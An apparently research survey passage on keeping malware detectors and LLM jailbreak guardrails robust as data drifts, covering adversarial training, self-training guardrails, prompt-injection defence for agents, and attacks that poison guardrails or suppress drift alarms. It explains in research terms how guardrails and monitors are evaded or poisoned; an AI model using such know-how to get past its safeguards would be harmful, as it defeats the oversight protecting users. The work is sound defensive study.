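A PCT update can look safe on clean data and still ruin a defence. In one replacement, it cut clean error from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised robust error from 40.7% to 84.1%. RCAT avoids this, but it hardly reduces robustness negative flips, which it was designed to prevent. They became rarer in seven of the ten replacements and more common in three, and the average reduction was 0.18 points, or about four of the 2,000 test images. In one of the ten cases, PCAT cut these flips from 5.15% to 3.15%, while RCAT only reached 5.05%. RCAT's benefit over plain replacement is clearer on clean inputs.

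Angioni and colleagues also prove that a learner penalized for such regressions still converges on the best permitted model as the number of training examples, n, grows, at the usual rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Their experiments are consistent with this assumption, because every update used 40,000 training images of the same ten classes.

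When a data stream drifts, the developer may no longer have the old images. After real drift, where the correct labels for some images change, keeping the new model's answers close to the old model's could preserve a mistake. A tester would have to check which old labels are still correct before counting flips.

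## Windows malware detectors retrained as malware changes

A malware detector has only two classes, but the programs in the malicious class change every month. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows detector built to cope with these changes and then trained it to resist the attacks. They tested each update on its own, so studies of longer update sequences are needed to find out whether such a defence lasts.

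### A detector that aligns old and new malware

*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvDA, a detector designed for a shortage of labels. Analysts can examine only a small share of each month's new files, and with so few labels, neither training a new model nor continuing to train the old one works well. The retrained detector may keep relying on features that old malware had and new malware lacks. For example, much disguised malware consists mainly of instructions that reserve storage space. A detector that learns to treat these instructions as a warning sign will miss malware without them and raise false alarms on harmless programs that contain them.

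AdvDA trains three networks on old and new files together. The generator g turns a file into a list of numerical features. From these features, the classifier f predicts whether the file is malicious, and the discriminator d predicts whether it is old or new. The "adversarial" in AdvDA's full name, adversarial domain adaptation, refers to the contest between g and d and has nothing to do with attackers. The objective is

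min over g, f of { L(f(g(X_S)), Y_S) + λ₁ L(f(g(X_T)), Y_T) + λ₂ Ω }

where X_S and Y_S are the old files and their labels, and X_T and Y_T are the new ones. The first two terms are classification losses. The third measures how well the best discriminator can tell old files from new:

Ω = max over d of { −L(d(g(X_S)), 0) − L(d(g(X_T)), 1) }

Both of the discriminator's losses, and therefore Ω, approach zero if it can infer a file's age perfectly from the features. If the features contain no information about age, the best discriminator can only give each answer a 50% probability, so each loss is log 2, about 0.69, and Ω falls to about −1.39. Lowering Ω therefore pushes the generator to drop features that indicate a file's age, while the classification losses push it to keep those that identify malware.

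On malware from August and September 2024, AdvDA needed 200 labelled files a month to match the accuracy of ordinary classifiers trained on more than 1,000 labelled files a month, which was three quarters of that month's malware.

That version of AdvDA represented each program as a graph of the possible paths through its code. Li, Akil and Bertino instead used greyscale images, in which consecutive bytes of the file become neighbouring pixels. In a benchmark comparison by Li, Iyengar and colleagues that used 20 labelled new files, AdvDA reached 96.6% accuracy on graphs and 88.6% on images. The robustness results below are for the less accurate image version and may not carry over to the graph version.

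### Five monthly updates and a common malware set

The malware comes from MB-24+, a dataset that Li and Bertino (2025) describe in *LFreeDA*. The dataset covers March to December 2024, except June. Each month has between 1,080 and 1,618 malicious files from 81 to 126 families. Between 27% and 50% of a month's families did not appear in the month before, although some of these may be older families that returned.

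Each update combines the same old data, files from March to May, with files from the latest month only. The first update adds 500 labelled files from July, both malicious and harmless, and the test uses August's malware. The last update adds files from November, but none from July to October, and the test uses December's malware.

The detector gives every file a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Li, Akil and Bertino used three thresholds, at which 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files would trigger an alarm. They measured attack success only on malware that all nine detectors in the study, with and without defences, caught before the attack.

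A detector that catches less malware can appear more robust when robustness is measured by the attack's success rate on the files it detects. Suppose a month has 100 malicious files, of which 40 are obvious, 40 are borderline and 20 escape every detector. An attack can hide the borderline files but not the obvious ones. Detector A catches all 80 obvious and borderline files, so the attack succeeds on half of them. Detector B catches only the obvious files, so the attack never succeeds. B appears more robust, but both catch the same 40 files under attack, and A catches twice as many as B without an attack. If the tester attacks only the 40 files that both detect, the success rate is zero for both.

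The common set makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the borderline files, which are probably the easiest to hide. The reported success rates are therefore probably lower than they would be across all the malware a detector catches. The set also depends on the weakest detector in the study and can be very small. At the strictest threshold, the nine detectors had only 54 of September's 1,337 malicious files in common, so each file changes the success rate by almost two percentage points.

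### Training against small changes to every pixel

The defence keeps AdvDA's objective but replaces some of the files with attacked versions. Training starts from that month's finished, undefended detector. The PGD version generates perturbations during training. For new files, these perturbations raise both the classification loss and Ω, so they also make old and new files easier to tell apart. Old files either stay clean or get their own perturbations. The next subsection describes a second defence, which trains on altered programs.

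The table gives attack success averaged over the five updates and three thresholds. Detection is the share of all malware the detector catches when there is no attack.

| Training | PGD, ε = 2/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Altered programs | Detection | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, new files only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
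| PGD at 2/255, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Altered programs, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered programs, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The undefended detector failed against every PGD attack. Training on attacked versions of old and new files cut the attacks' success rate to 3.2% at the smaller budget, but attacks with four times that budget still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training at the larger budget lowered that figure to 12.1% but also reduced detection to 57.5%.

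Also attacking the old files during training made a large difference, since the success rate was 28.6% when only the new files were attacked. Li, Akil and Bertino conclude that robustness to PGD carries over from old malware to new. The amount of data may also matter, because by their description the old training set has 8,000 or 9,000 files and the new one has 500. Attacking both therefore gives the detector far more attacked examples to learn from.

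These PGD attacks changed images without having to turn them back into working programs. Changing every pixel slightly would mean changing bytes throughout the file, which would usually break it. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this the inverse mapping problem, where a change to a detector's input may not match any possible change to the program. The 100% success rate therefore shows how fragile the image classifier is, but it doesn't show that an attacker could hide every malicious program.

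### Training against altered programs

The other attack, MalGuise, alters the program itself while preserving what it does. It has no access to the detector's parameters and queries the detector to search for alterations that lower the malware score.

MalGuise succeeded against the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, but it succeeded on more than 90% of files from the same test set against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li, Akil and Bertino think the image network ignores small local changes and that the generator removes more of their effect. The way the images are made could be another reason. Li and Bertino shrink every file's image to 56 × 56 pixels, which leaves one pixel for about every 330 bytes of a one-megabyte program. If the robustness study did the same, much of an alteration would disappear before reaching the network.

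Training on altered versions of the new malware reduced MalGuise's success rate to 5.1% and left detection almost unchanged. Altering the old malware as well reduced the success rate to 3.2%, but detection fell to 31.3%, and generating the altered files took nearly 18 hours. The share of malware still caught under attack, calculated like robust accuracy, is roughly 61% without a defence and 66% with altered new files, but only 30% with altered old and new files, even though attacks on that detector succeed least often.

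The damage may come from replacing the old malware files with altered versions, so that the detector lost unaltered examples from its largest source of malware. Training on both the altered and unaltered files might have avoided this, but the study did not include that option.

Neither defence helped against the other attack. Detectors trained on altered programs failed against every PGD attack, and PGD training left MalGuise's success rate between 10% and 15%, with no consistent improvement. However, PGD uses full knowledge of the detector and can change any pixel, whereas MalGuise uses only the detector's scores and must keep the program working. An attack with full knowledge that also keeps programs working would show how much each difference contributes to the gap, and it might well succeed more than 5.1% of the time against the second defence.

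### Old training attacks and old alarm thresholds

For each monthly update, Li, Akil and Bertino generated the altered programs once, against the undefended detector, and then trained the defended detector on them, so the programs were partly out of date. They tested the defended detector by running MalGuise against it again. Offline generation therefore gave some protection against new attacks, whereas for Fuzzy ARTMAP, standard offline training was worse than no defence.

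The difference has two likely explanations. First, the defended detector started from the parameters of the undefended one, so the two may have stayed similar enough for the old alterations to remain useful. Second, MalGuise makes the same kind of change each time, and a detector could learn to recognise its traces in any program. If the second explanation is right, the defence would work only while attackers keep using similar alterations. The study did not test regenerating the altered programs during training, so part of the 5.1% may still be due to using old attacks.

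The researchers also set the alarm thresholds using old data, the harmless files in the spring test set. Under the stated split, that set has at most about 2,000 harmless files, so the strictest threshold depends on about ten of them. Harmless software also changes, so a threshold set in spring may cause more false alarms by December. The experiment can't measure this because its harmless files have no dates and the researchers divided them at random between old and new data.

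No defended detector was trained further on a later month's files. A defence trained on July's files was tested on August's malware, and the next update started from a newly adapted, undefended detector. The five results show that the method works repeatedly, but not whether the robustness gained in July would survive further training on August's files, or whether attacks computed on July's detector would still fool August's.

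Li, Iyengar and colleagues found some evidence that altered examples stay useful for a month. They disguised September's test malware with an encryption tool and added 20 August files disguised with the same tool to the training data. Accuracy on the disguised September files rose by 11%. But the tool didn't adapt to the detector, so this was an easier test than a new MalGuise attack would be.

### Ordinary updates can undo a defence

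Even without an attack, an update can make a detector miss malware that it used to catch. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression and found that it affected up to 3–6% of malware after an update. They measure it with negative flips on clean inputs. When the previous version was also the best so far on the older data,

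forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

where positive flips are errors that the update corrected. If an update loses 5% of the files and gains another 5%, forgetting is zero, although an attacker can now reuse the lost 5%. *MADAR* (2025) describes this as a retrograde malware attack, in which criminals bring back old malware, or slightly changed versions of it, after a detector has forgotten it.

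Ghiani and colleagues used positive-congruent training to halve the regression rate in some settings. Angioni and colleagues found that the same method badly damaged the robustness of image classifiers, so a developer who uses it on a malware detector should test the updated detector against adversarial attacks as well as count its errors on unmodified samples.

McFadden and colleagues tested whether seven Android malware detectors stay robust when they are updated. Their attacker is a program that learns by trial and error which harmless material to add to malware so that a detector accepts it. To harden a detector, they trained 15 attackers against it in turn, retraining the detector after each one on the malware that had evaded detection. Some detectors then received monthly updates with 400 labelled files, chosen because the detector's classifications of them were uncertain. The table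 gives results averaged over three years. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1 on clean data | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
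| Hardening, then monthly updates with fresh attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates restored most of the accuracy lost to drift but raised the success rate of white-box attacks from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the developer also trained a new attacker on each month's malware and added the adversarial examples it produced to the update, the success rate was 0.6%. This is direct evidence that a detector can lose its robustness as it learns from clean data, and that repeating adversarial training with each update can largely prevent this.

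The attackers in this test had no training after the original training period, so the figures probably underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. In a separate test of hardened detectors without updates, white-box attackers of the same type averaged 9.9% success, compared with 0.1% in the table. The test periods differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the attackers in the separate test had trained against the hardened detectors. The 0.6% success rate against repeated hardening might also rise if the attacker could train against the updated detector.

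A defence can also become outdated because attackers gain new methods. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the available modifications. Against these detectors, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, and an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

### Updating less often

If updates gradually weaken a defence, a developer might want to retrain less often. In 400 experiments, Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that models retrained only when a monitor detected drift were slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule, but much more accurate than those never retrained. Retraining only after drift is detected saves computation, but gives attackers a reason to avoid setting off the monitor.

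Another approach is to use features that change more slowly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) run each program in an isolated environment and record what it does. A large language model writes detection rules from these records, and Trident combines the rules with a conventional classifier and the language model's own verdict. They trained Trident on files from September 2019 and earlier and tested it on the following twelve months. Its F1 score was 97.5 at the start and end of the test period, while that of the conventional classifier alone fell from 97.5 to 91. Without retraining, Trident did about as well as a conventional classifier updated monthly.

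However, a detector that stays the same gives attackers more time to study it, and any copies they have saved of it remain accurate. Drift can also make an unchanged detector easier to attack. When McFadden and colleagues did not retrain their Android detectors, black-box attacks succeeded on 78.7% of malware from the first year after training, 89.4% from the second and 95.4% from the third. These figures cover only malware that the detectors still caught before the attack. Newer malware probably lies closer to the decision boundary, so smaller changes can hide it.

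### One round of adversarial retraining or several

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared detectors given no adversarial retraining, one round of it, or repeated rounds. They trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of three Windows malware families. They attacked the detectors with MAB-malware, a tool that learns which changes help a program escape detection.

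For one-off retraining, they attacked the original detector, added the successful files to the training set and retrained. For repeated retraining, they attacked each new detector in turn and kept the successful files from all earlier rounds, until the tool found no new ones. They then attacked each finished detector on separate test files:

| Malware family | No adversarial retraining | One-off | Repeated |
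|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% evaded | 6.25% evaded | 0% evaded |
| Strab | 77.36% evaded | 45.28% evaded | 1.89% evaded |
| DCRat | 96.00% evaded | 90.00% evaded | 0% evaded |

Retraining once worked well for Mokes but hardly at all for DCRat. After the DCRat detector was retrained on 155 successful attacks on its predecessor, the tool found another 155 that fooled it. The tool found 155 more after the second retraining and none after the third. This is what one would expect if each update blocked only the attacks already in the detector's training data, until those attacks were varied enough to cover the rest.

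Repeated retraining also used more attacked files, so fresher attacks may not fully explain its success. For DCRat, it used 465 files, three times as many as one-off retraining. To separate the two effects, a tester could generate 465 different attacks on the original detector, train on all of them at once, and compare the result with that of repeated retraining.

The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious test files per family, which would make Strab's 1.89% a single file. Even if none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%. The gap for DCRat is too large to be chance, but Jurečková and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "near-total immunity". The data also didn't drift during the rounds, and every attack came from the same tool. The Android results are better evidence that repeated retraining works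 while malware changes, and they also show how far its protection can drop when attackers use changes the detector has never seen.

### Attacks that survive retraining with a new seed

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retraining alone would defeat attacks prepared on an old copy of Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment, so a wrong answer could send a malicious file to a scanner that wasn't designed for it. The public version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, which gave an attacker white-box access. The researchers fooled the network 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes without affecting how the file worked. With Google's permission, they also confirmed that a malicious file could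 get through Gmail this way.

They then trained new copies with different random starting parameters and a different order of training data. With a limit of ten changed bytes, direct attacks fooled the network on nearly every file, while attacks computed on one copy fooled another 35% of the time, so retraining helped. The success rate rose when the attacker trained several copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With enough copies, it approached that of a direct attack.

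The copies learned from similar data, so this experiment did not test the effect of drift. McFadden and colleagues tested it by training substitute detectors on Android files from either the same year as the target's or a different year. In both cases, altered files that fooled the substitute also fooled the target 59.4% of the time. A one-year difference in training data gave no measurable protection, but the substitutes were separate models, and an earlier version of the target itself might behave differently. An attacker who used the learned strategy and could query the target up to 20 times per file succeeded on 96.6% of files, regardless of the year.

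Adversarial training gave Magika limited protection. Nasr and colleagues computed attacks on the public version and used them to train a private one. The private version resisted transfer attacks up to the number of changed bytes it had trained on, but beyond that the attacks soon succeeded almost every time. Training against 10 changed bytes lowered Magika's clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it to below 90%, which is too low for a service that handles so many files. AdvDA was also vulnerable to PGD attacks with larger budgets than it had trained on.

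Gmail instead adopted a defence that scrambles the input bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES encryption, because more rounds made the files too hard for the network to classify. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The protection depends on keeping the deployed model and its key secret, since an attacker who obtained both could compute a white-box attack.

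## Jailbreak detectors updated on a stream of chats

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks, like malware, change because people keep looking for ways past the latest defences. Many services therefore put a separate classifier, often called a guardrail, in front of the chatbot to screen incoming prompts.

### Why the detector can change faster than the chatbot

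Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a large chatbot takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A detector only has to output a label, so it can be a small model, and updating it doesn't change the chatbot's other abilities. The paper's detector has 3 billion parameters.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor updates a commercial guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters within 16 to 24 hours of confirming a new kind of threat. The basic fine-tuning takes about six of those hours. When Sangfor's staff labelled the data and retrained the model by hand, an update took 40 to 90 hours.

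So the main obstacle to frequent updates is labeling rather than computation, because someone has to decide which new prompts are jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tested whether the detector could label them itself.

### A dataset with dates

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests collected from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests come from real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums, and the researchers checked these by hand.

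The other 3,000 are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 reusable jailbreak texts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on them. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. Two texts were never drawn, so the other 74 appear about 40 times each on average.

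A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much steeper decline in detection when the change was abrupt. The guardrail tested there caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests in a disguise it hadn't been trained on.

### Self-training, step by step

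Self-training means that a model learns from its own predictions. In the main experiment it works like this:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train the detector f_0 on them.
2. During the following week, the current detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training set and treat the detector's labels as correct.
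4. They retrain on everything collected so far, and the new detector labels the next week's prompts.

With D_t for the training set after week t and L for the classification loss, one update is

D_t = D_{t−1} ∪ { (x, f_{t−1}(x)) for every prompt x in week t }

f_t = the detector that minimises the total of L(f(x), y) over D_t

The self-trained detector received no human labels after the first month. At a threshold where 0.1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while a detector that was never updated missed about 4%. A detector retrained every week on correct labels also missed 0.3%. In a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks, a 0.3% miss rate means at most 12 missed prompts, compared with about 160 at 4%.

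The result depends on a good start. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with less initial data and with cheaper models. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm:

| Detector and initial data | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The same, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
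| The same, one month, only the last layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| A model about a third the size, one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

In the two middle rows, self-training did slightly worse than not updating the detector. Correct labels worked well in every row, so the weaker detectors could learn the new jailbreaks, and their own labeling mistakes must have held them back. Retraining less often made the problem worse. With one week of initial data, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 97.5% with weekly updates to 96.3% with updates every two months. For the best detector, keeping only the half of each week's prompts that it was least sure about, and so most likely to mislabel, cut the share from 99.8% to 97.8%.

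Differences of about a point in these variations don't mean much. Piet and colleagues ran only the main comparison with several random seeds, and the unchanged detector's score there had a margin of error of two points. The gap between own labels and correct labels is more convincing, at two to five points in the lower three rows.

### Why it works when drift is slow

Suppose a single number describes each prompt. Harmless prompts are at 0, jailbreaks are at 10, and the detector puts its boundary halfway, at 5. The next week, jailbreaks are at 7. The detector still labels them correctly, and retraining moves the boundary to 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7. A week later, jailbreaks are at 4. The original detector would miss them, but the updated one catches them, and retraining moves its boundary to 2.

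If the jailbreaks jump from 10 to 4 in one week, they fall on the harmless side of 5, so the detector labels them harmless and trains on those labels. The boundary moves to 7, midway between 4 and 10. The detector will now also miss a jailbreak at 6, which it would have caught before the update.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out the theory for linear classifiers. Let 1/R be the margin that training tries to keep between the data and the boundary, and let ρ be the farthest that any point moves in one step. If ρ is smaller than the margin, then

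new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. When the data move by half the margin, the multiplier is 4. Applied over and over, the bound grows exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the error really does grow that way. If the starting loss is zero, the classes stay separable and data are unlimited, the error stays at zero. This fits the finding that self-training needs a good first detector. But for some forty weekly updates the theory promises very little, and the case for self-training on jailbreaks rests on the experiment. Keeping the human-labelled first month in every training set probably helps too, since the method that Kumar and colleagues analysed trains only on the newest data.

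Under the theory, a new jailbreak technique that spreads gradually may still not count as slow change. It might account for 1% of jailbreaks in one month, 5% in the next and 20% in the one after, but each prompt that uses it may be far from anything the detector has learned. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by slowly mixing in more images from a distant period, and gradual self-training didn't help.

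New texts on JailbreakChat must therefore have resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. The sampling also made the task easier, because once the detector has labelled a few copies of a text correctly, the rest differ mainly in the attached harmful request. A stream of mostly new jailbreak texts would be a harder test.

Self-training also can't adapt to a change in the rules. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a given prompt never changes, so all the drift in their data is virtual. Ming and colleagues mention newly regulated content as one reason guardrails become outdated. If a new law forbids a familiar kind of request, a self-trained detector will keep labelling it harmless and retraining on that outdated label every week.

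A detector's mistakes on unfamiliar material can be one-sided. Before its updates, the Sangfor guardrail caught 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It also flagged 67% of harmless prompts with a role-play framing. If it had labelled its own training data, it would have labelled most of the harmful gambling requests as harmless. Sangfor instead has people confirm each new threat, and language models then write about 4,000 labelled examples of it.

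### A monitor that looks at behaviour

For entirely new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring. It needs no training on jailbreaks because it checks a prompt's effect on a chatbot rather than its wording.

The monitor first selects prompts whose answers an automatic moderation tool flags as harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor puts ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the same surrounding text and sends the resulting prompts to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm filters out prompts that work for only one request, since a chatbot that ignores the substitutions gives the same kind of harmful answer ten times.

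At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks, but the monitor did better on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while the monitor caught 51% and 79%.

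The monitor acts only after the chatbot has answered, so it can't replace the detector. It also raises false alarms when the moderation tool reacts to words such as "wound", or when the small chatbot answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to find new attacks for analysts, who can then add labelled examples to the detector's training data.

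A few examples of a jailbreak strategy may be enough to update a detector against it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many variations on a single observed example of each of six strategies, then fine-tuned a guardrail on these variations. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks using the same strategies, and by more than 15 for attacks using modified versions of them.

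### Drift is not an adversary

Piet and colleagues state that their attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to get around it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were targeting the safety training of chatbots. None of them had seen this detector or received an error message from it, and the dataset doesn't change when the detector is updated. The 0.3% therefore measures how well the detector keeps up with drift, and is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who tries variations until one gets through.

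The study also excludes automated attacks from its main dataset, on the grounds that they were rare and expensive and required expertise. That was reasonable for 2023, but the 2026 research described below routinely uses automated attackers in training.

Self-training gives an attacker who adapts to the detector a further advantage, because a jailbreak that the detector misses enters its training set labelled harmless, as in the jump from 10 to 4. Misses don't change an ordinary detector. Piet and colleagues write that self-training didn't poison their model because the drift was slow enough, but this concerns the detector's accidental errors. They didn't test an attacker who deliberately sends misleading prompts.

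Anyone who can use the chatbot can add to the stream, so such attackers are a realistic concern. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who controls about 1% of the training data can corrupt a guardrail that learns from observed jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step in Sangfor's system partly because of this risk, although it takes about two hours of work per threat. They tested every version of the guardrail on the same test sets, so their results show that the updates fixed known weaknesses, but not how the latest version handles attacks designed against it.

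### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Two 2026 papers train against an attacker that reacts. Neither uses a stream of real chats, but both compare a changing attacker with a fixed one, much as the malware studies compared repeated retraining with a single round.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter guardrail over 20 rounds. In each round, an automated attacker disguises harmful and harmless prompts so that the current guardrail misjudges them, and the guardrail then trains on the results. The attacker's set of strategies grows from 50 to 200 during training. Each disguised prompt keeps the label of the original prompt, so the guardrail's mistakes don't become training labels as they do in self-training.

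Qi and colleagues compared this with simpler versions that had the same budget and the same number of training examples. They measured unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags, averaged over nine public test sets:

| Attacks used in training | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| None (the guardrail before this training) | 84.7% |
| A fixed set, made by the final attacker with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
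| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New attacks each round, attacker gains strategies but ignores the current guardrail's responses | 91.7% |
| New attacks each round, attacker gains strategies and reacts to the current guardrail | 95.0% |

The second and fourth rows use the same 200 strategies, so the 2.9-point difference comes from generating the attacks online, against the current guardrail, rather than offline. Online generation clearly helps here. Letting the attacker develop alongside the guardrail adds another 2.5 points.

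Harmless prompts matter in training because a detector can reach high recall by flagging too much. On a test set of deliberately difficult harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the finished guardrail let 80% through, but still wrongly flagged one in five. It let 59% through when trained without disguised harmless prompts, and only 25% when trained with no harmless prompts at all, although its recall on unsafe prompts went up.

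The nine test sets are fixed, so the 95.0% also doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who reacts to the guardrail. Two other experiments come closer. Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guardrail at several stages of training and tested them against each other. Later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better, but the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail saved when the attacker had 50. They also excluded some families of attack from training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the early guardrail and 26% against the final one, compared with 49% when the training attacker never gained strategies. The training therefore carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of them still succeed, even without being adjusted to the final guardrail.

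Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, studied a related problem. Their defence, CoDeL, protects AI agents from instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page. It retrains the agent's own model and uses no separate detector, so its results don't transfer directly to jailbreak guardrails. Its value here is that the researchers froze one side at a time and recorded how often attacks succeeded during training:

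| What changes | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Training against a changing attacker produced a stronger defender than training against a frozen one. On a common benchmark after training, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the first defender and 9.7% of the time against the second. A developer who tracked only the training attacks would have chosen the weaker defender. Within three rounds, the frozen attacker's attacks succeeded only 4.5% of the time against it, and it eventually stopped them all, so it had nothing more to learn from them. The benefit of a changing attacker is close in size to DARWIN's, where it cut the share of missed harmful prompts from 10.4% to 5.0%.

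Yang, Ou and colleagues then tested the finished model, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. The attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 8.1% on one set and 12.4% on the other, but was still lower than for the other defences they tested. A similar test of the self-trained jailbreak detector would let an attacker query each week's version and leave the successful prompts in the stream, so that the next update trains on their wrong labels.

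## Attacks that hide from or trigger drift alarms

The jailbreak detector learned from new chats every week, whether or not the chats had changed. Many systems save computation by retraining only when a monitor reports drift. This lowers accuracy only slightly, as Berruz Chungata and colleagues found with classifiers that distinguish families of Android malware. Their small neural network averaged 93.8% to 94.9% accuracy, depending on the monitor, compared with 96.7% when retrained on every batch of 50 files, and it needed 58% to 69% fewer retrainings. These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test files, but they did so for both policies. In an earlier study, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) used one of the same monitors and came within about 1% of the accuracy of scheduled retraining.

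Neither study included an attacker. If a system retrains only when an alarm fires, an attacker can try to suppress the alarm while real drift makes the model outdated. The attacker can also fake drift so that the system replaces a good model with one trained on bad data.

### How drift monitors work

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004, watches the model's errors. After t examples, let p_t be the error rate so far and s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t) its standard deviation. DDM remembers the values from the point where their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and signals

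warning when p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift when p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

If the low point was a 10% error rate after 1,000 examples, the warning comes when the sum reaches 11.9% and the drift signal when it reaches 12.8%. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual response, in which the system starts storing recent examples at the warning, trains a new classifier on them in the background, and replaces the old classifier with it at the drift signal. Whoever supplied the examples between the two signals therefore has a lot of influence over the new classifier.

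DDM needs correct labels. Other monitors need only the inputs or the model's outputs, and compare a recent window of data with a reference window. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

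where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Population Stability Index (PSI) sorts values into bins and adds up (c − r) · log(c/r) over the bins, where r and c are a bin's shares of the reference and current data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together, using the similarities between pairs of examples.

All of these detectors need a threshold, and a sensitive one causes false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran several monitors for 30 simulated days on census-style data that didn't drift. With the usual PSI threshold of 0.2, the alarm went off every day with batches of 50 examples, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. KS gave less than one false alarm in 30 days. Even a single daily test at the 5% level should average 1.5, so the code may have been stricter than the description. MMD also gave few false alarms, but it almost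 never detected a real shift in one feature. Operators who get too many false alarms may raise the threshold or stop paying attention, and either makes an attack easier to miss.

### Changes that the monitor doesn't measure

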